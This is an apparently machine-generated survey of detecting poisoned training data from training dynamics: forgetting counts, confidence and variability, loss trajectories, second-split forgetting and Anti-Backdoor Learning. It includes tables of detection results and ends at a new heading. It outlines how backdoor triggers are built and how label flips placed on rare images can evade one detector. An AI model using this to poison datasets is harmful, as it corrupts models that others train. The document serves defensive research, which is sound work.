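# Forgetting events, loss trajectories and dataset cartography for detecting poisoned training data

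## What is recorded about each training example, and which poisons it should reveal

Training dynamics are the record of a model's outputs on individual training examples throughout training. Researchers have used these records to find which examples a model learns easily and which are mislabeled. Some have since applied them to data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training examples to change what the trained model does. If the records of poisoned examples differ from those of the rest, a defender may be able to find the poisoned examples, delete them and retrain on what is left.

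Poisoning is a problem because the people who train models rarely produce their own data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes how outsiders can put corrupted files on the web and wait for automated collection to pick them up. The defender in this situation has no say over the data but fully controls the training run, and so can log whatever the model does at any point in training. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui et al., 2024) assumes a victim of this kind, who runs well-tested internal code on an external dataset too large to check by hand.

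Most of the models in question are classifiers: neural networks that take an input $x$, such as an image or a sentence, and return a probability for each possible label. Supervised training needs a set of examples, each of them an input $x_i$ with an assigned label $y_i$. The loss on an example measures how badly the model's output fits that label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) = -\ln p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta),$$

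where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss is zero when the model gives the assigned label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training draws a small batch of examples (a minibatch), computes the average loss on it, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this average. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

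This procedure doesn't check whether the assigned label is correct. The loss on a photograph of a cat labeled "dog" falls as the model becomes more confident in "dog", and an attacker who controls a few labels or images can exploit that.

### Kinds of poison

The simplest attack is label flipping, in which the attacker changes labels but not inputs. Goldblum and colleagues cite early work by Biggio and colleagues (2011) on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in which well-chosen flips harmed even learners trained for robustness. A flipped label looks exactly like an annotator's mistake, so experiments on accidental mislabeling apply fairly directly. The attack uses no hidden signal, and its effects appear on ordinary inputs.

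A backdoor is more selective. It is a behavior, learned from poisoned examples, that appears only when the input carries a trigger, and the model otherwise works normally. In a demonstration by Gu and colleagues (2017), which Goldblum and colleagues also describe, a small yellow sticker on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. The basic recipe is dirty-label poisoning: take some natural images, add the trigger, and change their labels to the target class. A trigger may be a patch of a few pixels in one corner, or it may be a faint pattern $t$ spread over the whole image,

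$$x_{\text{poisoned}} = \alpha t + (1-\alpha)\,x,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the overlay. For one random-noise pattern Alex and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.075$, so that the pattern contributed 7.5% of each pixel's value. The content of a dirty-label image contradicts its label, and only the trigger connects the two.

Someone who inspects the dataset can notice such a contradiction. Clean-label poisoning avoids it by altering only images that already belong to the target class and keeping their correct labels. For example, Alex and colleagues added faint sinusoidal stripes to images of a single class. However, the model can learn these images from their content and ignore the trigger. Turner and colleagues (2019) therefore first perturbed the images toward other classes, which makes the content harder to learn from, and then added the trigger. Other attacks keep the trigger out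 of the training data altogether. The survey by Goldblum and colleagues lists an image attack whose poisons resemble triggered images only in the network's internal features, and a text attack whose poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger's words.

A universal backdoor activates on any input with the trigger, whereas a partial backdoor activates only when the trigger appears on an input from one source class that the attacker has chosen. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, stress that the choice between them is independent of the trigger's design, since the same patch can be used for either. If the patch indicates the target class on every image, the model has a very simple rule to learn, but if it does so only on pictures of trucks, the model must also recognize the truck, and the poisoned examples have more in common with ordinary ones.

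### The statistics

The classification statistics are all computed from the model's output on an example at a series of checkpoints, but they differ in how much of that history they preserve.

The coarsest asks only whether the model was right. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, write $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ for the label to which the model gives the highest probability after $t$ updates, and set $\mathrm{acc}_i^t = 1$ if $\hat{y}_i^{\,t} = y_i$ and $0$ otherwise. A forgetting event occurs when

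$$\mathrm{acc}_i^{t} > \mathrm{acc}_i^{t+1},$$

that is, when the model classifies the example correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. The opposite change is a learning event. An example is unforgettable if the model learns it at some finite time $t^*$ and never gets it wrong again:

$$t^* < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{acc}_i^k = 1 \ \text{ for all } k \ge t^*.$$

An example that the model never learns also has no forgetting events, but it does not count as unforgettable. Toneva and colleagues rank it as if the model had forgotten it infinitely often. Without this correction, the raw counts would group the hardest examples with the easiest.

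Confidence and variability keep the probabilities themselves. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, define confidence as the mean probability of the label over $E$ epochs, and variability as the standard deviation of the same numbers:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta^{(e)}), \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta^{(e)}) - \hat{\mu}_i\right)^2}.$$

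Here $\theta^{(e)}$ denotes the parameters at the end of epoch $e$. Swayamdipta and colleagues call $y_i$ the true label, but in a poisoned dataset it can only be the assigned label, since the defender does not know which labels are true. Confidence therefore refers to the probability of the assigned label, even when the model predicts a different one. A model that is 95% sure a picture shows a cat has at most 5% confidence in the label "dog". Low variability is also ambiguous, because the model may be consistently right or consistently wrong about the example. Swayamdipta and colleagues also use a cruder measure, correctness, which is the fraction of epochs in which the model predicts the assigned label.

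The loss trajectory discards nothing. Alex and colleagues define it as the sequence of an example's losses after each epoch,

$$\mathbf{s}_i^t = \big(\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta_1),\ \ell(x_i,y_i;\theta_2),\ \ldots,\ \ell(x_i,y_i;\theta_t)\big).$$

With cross-entropy, the loss trajectory holds the same information as the sequence of probabilities, on a different scale. A drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a drop from 0.10 to 0.01 adds 2.3, so comparisons between trajectories give most weight to the moments when the model was badly wrong. The trajectory also preserves the order of the epochs, which confidence and variability ignore. Those two measures can therefore be the same for an example that the model learned late and one that it learned early and then lost. Loss is also defined for tasks without classes, such as predicting a number, where "correct" and "incorrect"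 have no natural meaning.

### Storage and timing

All of these methods need little storage. The algorithm of Toneva and colleagues keeps two numbers per example, the result of the last check and a counter. Confidence and variability need a running sum of the probabilities and another of their squares. A full trajectory takes one number per epoch, which for 50,000 images and 30 epochs comes to 1.5 million numbers, or a few megabytes. The main burden is the computation needed to run the model on the examples, and the methods differ in how much they require.

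Counting forgetting events exactly would require predictions on the entire dataset after every update. Toneva and colleagues consider this far too much computation, so they check an example only when it appears in a minibatch, just before the update on that minibatch, using a prediction that training computes anyway. The resulting count is a lower bound because it misses any forgetting and relearning between two appearances of the example.

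Measuring at the end of each epoch compares all examples under the same parameters, whereas measuring each minibatch during training compares examples under different ones. Alex and colleagues therefore make a separate pass over the training set, without computing gradients. Measurements can also be more frequent. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) describes running the model over all 60,000 training examples every half epoch and recording its raw score for the label instead of the probability. Swayamdipta and colleagues note that one could measure every few steps, provided one skips the first few, before optimization has stabilized. They counted every epoch from the first, because on a large dataset even the first epoch contains many updates. They trained for only five or six epochs, as is common when fine-tuning a pretrained language model,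 while Toneva and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 200, so statistics with the same name can summarize very different numbers of measurements.

Data augmentation also affects what is recorded. Image models usually train on copies of each picture that have been randomly shifted, mirrored or partly blanked out, and a check made within the minibatch uses the altered copy. Toneva and colleagues trained their main image network this way, so some of their forgetting events may reflect an unlucky crop more than a change in the model. Augmentation can also remove a backdoor trigger, because a shift of a few pixels can push a small corner patch out of the frame and blanking can cover it. The check then uses an image with the wrong label and no trigger, which should look hard even if the model has learned the trigger perfectly. Alex and colleagues switched augmentation off while they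 recorded trajectories.

### A six-epoch example

The numbers in this example are invented. A two-class model trains for six epochs, and a defender records the probability it gives to the assigned label for three examples: a clean one, a dirty-label backdoored one, and one with a wrong label and no trigger.

| Example | Probability of the assigned label, epochs 1 to 6 | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events |
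|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.45, 0.65, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Backdoored | 0.60, 0.95, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Mislabeled | 0.20, 0.60, 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2 |

With two classes, the model is right whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. It gets the clean example wrong once and then right five times in a row, which counts as one learning event and no forgetting events. On the mislabeled example it alternates between wrong and right, and the drops at epochs 3 and 5 are the two forgetting events. That example's probabilities differ from their mean of 0.50 by −0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The squares of these differences add up to 0.28 and average about 0.047, and the square root of that average gives a variability of 0.22.

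The timing of the checks could change how an example is classified. If the defender had checked only after epochs 2, 4 and 6, they would have recorded 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 for the mislabeled example, a steady climb with no forgetting. If they had checked only after epochs 1, 3 and 5, they would have recorded 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and the example would have counted as never learned.

Losses separate the clean example from the backdoored one, but forgetting counts do not, since both examples are unforgettable. The clean example's losses are 0.80, 0.43, 0.22, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.05, while the backdoored example's are 0.51, 0.05, and then 0.01 for the rest of training. The backdoored example therefore reaches a loss of 0.05 by epoch 2, and the clean one only at epoch 6. The absolute gap is widest at epoch 2 (0.38) and shrinks to 0.04 by the end, so a detector that relies on the size of the gap works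 better if it uses losses from early in training.

These rows suggest two opposite expectations about poisoned examples. The first is that a poisoned example should look unusually hard, with a record like the bottom row, because its label conflicts with its content and with what the model learns from clean data. The second is that it should look unusually easy, with a record like the middle row, because the trigger is a simple feature that predicts the label every time. A dirty-label backdoor gives grounds for both, since its content contradicts its label, as in a mislabeled image, but its trigger lets the model learn that label anyway.

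According to Alex and colleagues, the method *Anti-Backdoor Learning* and later work by Khaddaj and colleagues assume that a model learns backdoored examples more easily than clean ones, while Hayase and colleagues treat backdoored examples as anomalies that conflict with natural features and are harder to learn. Alex and colleagues hold that each claim is correct in its own setting. This seems right, and much of the difference probably depends on how often the model sees the trigger. If only 25 of 50,000 images carry a faint pattern, the model has few chances to learn which label goes with it, and until it does, those images are in effect mislabeled. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) shows that the loss on images with a patch trigger falls faster as the poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the training set, rises from 1% to 5% and 10%.

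The two expectations fit other kinds of poison less well. Label flips have no trigger and should look hard. Clean-label poisons have no conflict between label and content, so the first argument does not apply unless the attacker has deliberately made the content difficult. The second applies only if the trigger is present in the training images. Partial backdoors weaken the second argument because the trigger alone no longer determines the label.

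Clean data also contains both easy examples and hard ones, such as odd or badly lit photographs. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the great majority of examples in their text datasets combined high confidence with low variability. A poison that the model learns easily may therefore fall within this majority.

### Detection rate, false positives and precision

A detector uses these statistics to flag examples that may be poisoned. Its detection rate $D$, or recall, is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate $F$ is the share of clean examples it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, $TP/(TP+FP)$, where $TP$ is the number of poisoned examples flagged and $FP$ is the number of clean ones flagged.

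Precision depends on the dataset as well as on the detector. Take $N$ training examples and a poisoning rate $r$. There are $rN$ poisoned examples, of which the detector flags $DrN$, and $(1-r)N$ clean ones, of which it flags $F(1-r)N$. Dividing the first number of flags by the total, and cancelling $N$, gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rD}{rD + (1-r)F}.$$

When the poisoning rate $r$ is small, even a tiny false positive rate $F$ can flag more clean examples than poisoned ones. For Telltale, a detector that works on loss trajectories, Gao and colleagues report a detection rate of at least 95.52% (they call it detection accuracy) and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% across all their evaluations. A detector with exactly these two values would have a precision of about 95% at a poisoning rate of 10% and about 61% at a rate of 1%. The slides for *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* claim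 effectiveness at rates as low as 0.05%, which means 25 poisons in a set of 50,000 images. At that rate, the same detector would flag about 24 poisoned images and 305 clean ones, for a precision of roughly 7%. This illustration uses worst-case bounds, so Telltale's actual precision at that rate may well be higher. For half the flagged images to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%. On a dataset with no poison, which Gao and colleagues regard as a common situation, every flag is a false positive.

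How much low precision matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged examples. If the defender deletes them and retrains, the new model is judged by its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's target class. Alex and colleagues exclude images that already belong to that class from the attack success rate. In one of their experiments, 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, carried a random-noise trigger. They applied Spectral Signatures, an older method that inspects the network's internal activations and always removes 15% of the data. Because it deleted fifteen times as many examples as there were poisons, its precision could not exceed 7%. Even so, the attack success rate fell from 99.99% to 1.82%, while clean accuracy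 fell only from 92.71% to 91.50%. Low precision would matter more if a data buyer used the same list to decide which contributors to stop paying, because most of those contributors would be honest.

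## Forgetting counts and mislabeled images

Mislabeled images are the simplest test of whether training dynamics reveal wrong labels, because nothing in such an image supports its label. Toneva and colleagues ran this test as part of a broader study of whether networks forget what they have learned while training on a single task, much as they often do when moving from one task to another. They used three image collections: the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, the same digits with their pixels shuffled in one fixed order, and CIFAR-10. A small convolutional network reached a test error of 0.8% on the digits, and ResNet18, a larger network, reached 3.99% on CIFAR-10.

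### How much the networks forgot

The share of examples that a network never forgot varied widely between datasets. In all five training runs, which started from different random points (seeds), 91.7% of the MNIST digits were unforgettable, compared with 75.3% of the shuffled digits and 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a tenth as many images in each, the share was 7.62%. Unforgettable pictures tended to be obvious, such as a plane against a clear sky.

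The counts were also quite stable. The average correlation was 89.2% between two seeds and 97.6% between the summed counts of two groups of five seeds. Toneva and colleagues trained a copy of the network with shuffled updates to see how much forgetting could happen by chance, and the copy forgot each image at most twice. The ranking of CIFAR-10 images changed little after epoch 75 of 200, and a much simpler network picked out largely the same unforgettable images as ResNet18. A defender could therefore save compute by using a small model to get the counts.

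Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10, or 10,000 images. None of these images was unforgettable, and the most forgotten images in the dataset were mislabeled. The network forgot the same images much less often when they had their original labels. Toneva and colleagues report these results only as histograms, without average counts for the two groups or a detection rate at any threshold.

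If a defender flagged every image that the model forgot in any of five runs, they would catch all 10,000 mislabeled images. They would also flag about 69% of the 40,000 clean ones, assuming that clean images behave as they did in the uncorrupted dataset, so precision would be about 27%. A higher threshold would improve precision but miss some of the mislabeled images.

### Why a wrong label is hard to retain

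A linear classifier shows the mechanism in its simplest form. It multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix of weights to get one raw score, or logit, for each class, and then converts the logits $z(x)$ into probabilities. One training step on another example $(x', y')$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the logits of $x$ by

$$\Delta z(x) = \eta\,(x' \cdot x)\,\big(e_{y'} - p(x')\big),$$

where $e_{y'}$ is a vector with a 1 for the label $y'$ and 0 elsewhere, and $p(x')$ holds the model's current probabilities for $x'$. Each step thus pushes similar inputs toward the label $y'$. The push grows with the similarity $x' \cdot x$ and with the model's remaining error on $x'$. In a deep network the measure of similarity is more complicated and changes during training, but the same reasoning is a useful guide.

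As an example with invented numbers, suppose a two-class training set contains a cat labeled "dog" and 50 correctly labeled cats. The mislabeled image has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.1 to each of the other cats, and the model gives it a 0.4 probability of being a dog. A training step on this image moves the gap between its two logits by $1.2\eta$ toward "dog". Early in training, when the model gives the other cats a 0.6 probability of being cats, a step on each of them moves the gap by $0.08\eta$ toward "cat", or $4\eta$ for all 50. Once that probability reaches 0.9, their combined effect falls to $1\eta$, which is less than $1.2\eta$, so the net change is toward "dog".

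Forgetting events on this image are most likely in the middle of training, when the opposing pushes are nearly equal. Before that, the model consistently predicts "cat", so it hasn't yet learned the wrong label and can't forget it. Afterwards, it may have memorized the wrong label permanently.

Measurements on real networks fit this account. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) reports that, on a version of CIFAR-10 that human annotators had labeled badly, confidence in the true class rose fastest early in training, even for mislabeled images. The paper attributes this to correctly labeled examples dominating the early updates. The updates from an example shrink as the model fits it, so the mislabeled examples dominate later. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports that training accuracy on mislabeled CIFAR-10 images first fell and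 then rose to 100%.

A training step on the mislabeled cat, in turn, makes the model slightly more likely to label similar cats "dog". This may help explain a finding in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025). When a model begins to fit mislabeled examples, it starts to forget much more of its training data, and the forgetting subsides only after a turning point. Some of the forgotten examples are probably clean.

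Toneva and colleagues found that each of the 36 most forgotten images in CIFAR-100 appears more than once in the training set under different labels, so each update on one copy directly undoes the update on another. One picture, for example, is labeled both "girl" and "baby".

### Clean images with high counts

The same mechanism can give correctly labeled images high counts. When a picture is ambiguous, such as one of a small dog that resembles a cat, updates on images from both classes shift its prediction. A rare picture, such as a bus seen from behind, has few similar images with the same label to restore its prediction after other updates shift it. A high count therefore indicates that the rest of the dataset gives an example's label little support, and a labeling error is only one possible reason.

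Toneva and colleagues kept the labels unchanged and added random noise to 20% of the CIFAR-10 images. The noise had a standard deviation ten times that of the data. The resulting distribution of forgetting events resembled the one that wrong labels had produced.

Deleting the most forgotten images can also lower accuracy. When Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 that the model forgot least, the retrained network performed about as well as before. When they instead removed blocks of 5,000 images, accuracy generally fell more for blocks with higher forgetting counts. The drop became smaller only at the highest counts, which they took as a sign that some of the most forgotten images hurt performance and may be outliers or mislabeled.

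### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, proposed a way to separate these causes. Their procedure divides the training set at random into halves $S_A$ and $S_B$. The defender first trains a network on $S_A$ until it classifies every example there correctly, wrong labels included. Training then continues from the same weights on $S_B$ alone, and after each epoch the defender checks the network's predictions on $S_A$. The second-split forgetting time of an example in $S_A$ is the first epoch from which the network never again predicts its assigned label:

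$$\mathrm{ssft}_i = \min\{\,t^* : \hat{y}_i^{\,t} \neq y_i \ \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\,\}.$$

An early forgetting time is grounds for suspicion. To score the whole dataset, the defender has to repeat the procedure with the halves exchanged.

In the second phase, the model trains only on images other than the example itself. For the cat labeled "dog", $S_B$ contains many correctly labeled cats, which quickly change the prediction. For a rare but correctly labeled image, $S_B$ contains almost nothing similar, so the prediction drifts slowly. Maini and colleagues also distinguish complex examples, which come from a group that is harder to learn but well represented. For these, $S_B$ contains many similar examples with the same label, which keep the prediction from changing.

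Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models with far more parameters than examples, assuming that $S_A$ contains one mislabeled and one rare example and $S_B$ contains neither. With high probability, at some point in the second phase the model has forgotten the wrong label but still classifies the rare example correctly. If training on $S_B$ continues forever, the model also forgets the rare example but retains the complex ones.

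They then tested each kind of difficulty separately:

- For mislabeled examples, they changed 10% of the labels in both halves of CIFAR-10. The network learned many of the mislabeled images at the same time as clean ones, but in the second phase it forgot them quickly, while it never forgot a large share of the clean images.
- For complex examples, they mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with the much simpler MNIST digits and again added 10% wrong labels. Many clean photographs took as long to learn as the mislabeled images, but second-split forgetting separated the two groups clearly.
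- For rare examples, they merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones, each with subgroups that ranged from 500 images down to about 30. Learning time depended strongly on the size of the subgroup, whereas forgetting time hardly did.

The table gives their results for finding randomly changed labels at a noise rate of 10%. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random mislabeled example as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Learning time is the epoch from which the network always classifies the example correctly. Correct epochs and confidence are the correctness and confidence statistics from dataset cartography. Imagenette contains photographs in ten classes, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

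| Dataset | Forgetting count | Learning time | Correct epochs | Confidence | Second-split forgetting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 |
| EMNIST | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

Second-split forgetting performs well throughout, with a clear gain over the alternatives on Imagenette. Confidence is slightly better on CIFAR-10, and the number of correct epochs is better on CIFAR-100, so Maini and colleagues overstate the result in claiming that second-split forgetting beats the alternatives on every dataset. Combining the ranks for learning time and forgetting time gave 0.957 on Imagenette, 0.958 on CIFAR-10 and 0.926 on CIFAR-100, higher than any single statistic in the table.

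Forgetting counts do much worse. On three datasets they score below 0.5, which means that clean examples tended to have higher counts than mislabeled ones. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network often learns mislabeled examples so late that few epochs remain in which to forget them. The training schedules make this plausible, and it may explain the apparent contradiction with Toneva and colleagues. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on randomly altered images, which makes wrong labels harder to memorize, and ranked never-learned examples highest. Maini and colleagues trained for at most 100 epochs, and stopped sooner if the network had classified the whole training set correctly for five epochs.

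Second-split forgetting was more stable between seeds than learning time, with a correlation of about 0.8 compared with somewhat over 0.5 for learning time. It also still separated mislabeled images when Maini and colleagues switched to the Adam optimizer, under which the network learned most clean and mislabeled images at about the same time. But it depends on the learning rate in the second phase. If the rate is too low, the network fits $S_B$ without forgetting much of $S_A$, and if it is too high, the network may forget everything.

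The method can also flag correctly labeled images. Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, and it soon forgot horses against blue backgrounds and airplanes against green ones, apparently because it had relied on the background.

### Results from 2025

More recent work has mostly moved from counting changes in the prediction to averaging over epochs. In *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared forgetting events with a simpler statistic, the number of epochs in which the prediction disagrees with the assigned label. They used each statistic to estimate which labels were wrong, retrained the model accordingly and measured its test accuracy. With 60% of CIFAR-100 labels wrong at random, every forgetting count was still zero after one epoch. Recording for two epochs led to an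 accuracy of 65.8% with forgetting events and 80.9% with disagreements, and recording for eight led to 75.8% and 79.6%. The gap vanished in a second experiment, in which the errors depended on the image. Although Zhang and colleagues were testing a statistic they had proposed, their explanation agrees with the mechanism above, that a model cannot forget a label it has not yet learned.

The broadest comparison is by Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, who tested detectors in 17 settings with images and tables of data. Each detector flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, and the score was the share of wrong labels it missed. The most consistent method averages the probabilities of all classes over training and then compares the assigned label with its strongest competitor:

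$$S_i = \ln \frac{\max_{k \neq y_i} \bar{p}_{i,k}}{\bar{p}_{i,y_i}}.$$

Here $\bar{p}_{i,k}$ is the mean probability of class $k$, so the denominator is the example's confidence. The numerator adds information about where the rest of the probability went. Suppose two images both have a confidence of 0.3. If the first has a mean probability of 0.6 for "cat", its score is 0.69, and it looks like a cat with the wrong label. If the second image's highest probability for any other class is 0.1, its score is −1.10, and it looks more like a difficult picture.

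The difference was largest when all the mislabeled images from a class had the same wrong label. With 20% errors of this kind on CIFAR-100, confidence alone missed 41.4% of them and the score above missed 17.7%. With errors spread evenly over all classes, the two missed 9.8% and 9.5%. Real annotation errors were harder to find. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 9% of its labels wrong through human error, the score missed 23.4% of the errors, and the epoch at which the model first predicted the label missed 47.1%. *LiLAW* (2025), which proposes a different method, reports that a related statistic, the average gap between the logits, reached an AUC of 0.968 after only three epochs on CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong.

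Pickler and colleagues did not test forgetting counts or second-split forgetting. They compared only methods that work from a conventional training run, which rules out a second phase, so it is unclear how second-split forgetting compares with the best averages. But there is now little reason to prefer a plain forgetting count for finding label errors.

### Label flips and backdoors

Confidence alone did badly on one-directional label errors. An attacker who flips labels from one class to another creates roughly this kind of error, so a defender should also look at the competing class.

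Precision would also fall if the attacker flipped fewer labels than were wrong in the experiments. On the CIFAR-10 version with 9% human errors, the best score had a precision of 76.6%. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of about 25%.

An attacker could also evade second-split forgetting by concentrating label flips on an unusual kind of image. In a simulation, Maini and colleagues placed mislabeled examples in rare groups, and the model forgot them about as slowly as it forgot correctly labeled rare examples. This happened because the second half of the training data contained too few similar examples to correct them.

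Unlike randomly mislabeled images, images that carry a backdoor trigger reinforce one another during training. Suppose 500 pictures of various classes share a patch and the label "dog". In the linear model, the patch makes these pictures more similar, so a training step on any one of them pushes the others toward "dog". Their content still pushes the other way, but the patch is a consistent cue for the wrong label, which a randomly mislabeled cat lacks. A random split into halves would not remove this effect, since about 250 of the pictures would land in $S_B$ and the model would still learn the trigger from them. The experiments on wrong labels therefore give no reason to expect a model to forget backdoored examples.

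## Anti-Backdoor Learning and low loss early in training

Networks often learn the wrong labels of backdoored images early in training, unlike those of randomly mislabeled images. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Lyu and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a small network on each version, and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean images was still falling steadily.

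The loss on patched images also falls faster at higher poisoning rates. Li and colleagues conclude more generally that it falls faster for attacks with higher success rates. Their results support this only loosely, because two of the three attacks for which the loss fell more slowly still succeeded on more than 99% of triggered test images.

### Why a network can learn a trigger early

Networks are thought to learn poisoned images quickly because many of them share one simple feature that always predicts the same label. Clean images of dogs vary in breed, pose and background, so a network needs many features to recognize them all. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) connects fast trigger learning to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest predictive features first. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses,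 adds that all poisoned images pull the model toward one class, so their updates should point in more similar directions than those of clean images. It also found much larger gradients on poisoned images, especially in early epochs.

The linear model from the previous section shows how the poisoning rate affects this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cat image with a patch and the label "dog" has a similarity of 0.2 to every other poisoned image because of the patch, and 0.1 to every clean cat because of its content. At the start of training, when the model gives all ten classes equal probability, a step on another image moves the gap between "dog" and "cat" by $\eta$ times the similarity. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the 5,000 poisoned images push the patched cat toward "dog" by about $1{,}000\eta$ in total, and the 4,500 clean cats push it toward "cat" by $450\eta$. At a rate of 1%,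 the totals are $100\eta$ toward "dog" and $495\eta$ toward "cat". At this lower rate, the model first classifies the patched cat as a cat, and switches to "dog" only once it fits the clean cats well and their updates have shrunk.

A more visible trigger also makes poisoned images easier to fit, but it does not always make the backdoor more effective. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows mathematically that the model's reliance on the trigger peaks at a finite trigger strength. Beyond that point, the model separates the poisoned images so easily that their loss provides almost no gradient for learning the trigger further. Poisoned images can therefore have very low loss even when the backdoor is fairly weak.

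### The isolation stage

Li and colleagues reject the obvious defense of deleting the images with the lowest loss after, say, five epochs, because the curves show averages and some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point. Some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the ones left behind may be enough for an attack to work. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too.

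They therefore change the loss function so that the gap persists:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(x,y;\theta)-\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

Anti-Backdoor Learning uses local gradient ascent. While an example's loss is above the threshold $\gamma$, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below $\gamma$, the gradient's sign flips and training raises the loss again. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, clean examples hover around a probability of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ for the assigned label.

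The rule also pushes the loss of poisoned examples back up, so it isn't obvious why they should stay below the threshold. Li and colleagues say they do because their loss drops so much faster. The shape of the cross-entropy loss suggests a more specific reason. The push on the label's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the label. This is 0.39 at a loss of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01. The push is therefore strong on an example whose loss drifts slowly down to the threshold, but very weak on one whose loss has already fallen far below it.

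After epoch 20 of 100, the defender ranks all training examples by loss and isolates the 1% with the lowest loss. Doing this after epoch 10, 30 or 40 gave similar results.

The network then trains on the full dataset for another 60 epochs to recover its accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, training raises the loss on the isolated images, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

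### Precision of the isolated set

The modified loss isolates poisoned images much more precisely than the ordinary loss. Li and colleagues tested both by adding a patch to 10% of the images and isolating the 1% with the lowest loss at epoch 20. With the ordinary loss, 26% of the isolated CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, compared with the 10% that random selection would give. The share was 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and 89% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. With the modified loss, it was 100% on all three datasets, whether $\gamma$ was 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5.

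Anti-Backdoor Learning also compares low-loss isolation with Activation Clustering, which groups training images by the network's internal activations, and with Spectral Signatures. Each method selected 1% of CIFAR-10 under six attacks. The two older methods did well against a patch and a watermark-like trigger but poorly against the other four attacks. Low-loss isolation had the highest precision against all six. The comparison measures how much of a small selection is poisoned, so it gives little evidence of how well any of the methods would find the remaining poisons.

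Li and colleagues give the precision for each attack only in a chart. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, retested the method on CIFAR-10 and published detection and false positive rates. The last column of the table is calculated from these rates.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
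| Patch | 5% | 94.8% | 0.68% | 88% |
| Watermark | 5% | 88.4% | 2.18% | 68% |
| Blended pattern | 5% | 87.7% | 0.64% | 88% |
| Different trigger for each image | 5% | 93.0% | 1.42% | 78% |
| Artificial reflection | 5% | 87.5% | 0.65% | 88% |
| Sinusoidal stripes (clean-label) | 8% | 90.6% | 0.49% | 94% |
| Patch with perturbed content (clean-label) | 8% | 92.5% | 1.44% | 85% |

At these poisoning rates, selecting 1% of the dataset cannot catch about 90% of the poisoned examples. The figures imply that the method flagged about 5% to 9% of the dataset, close to the true number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know. Even then, it missed between 5% and 13% of the poisoned examples.

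### What 500 images can achieve

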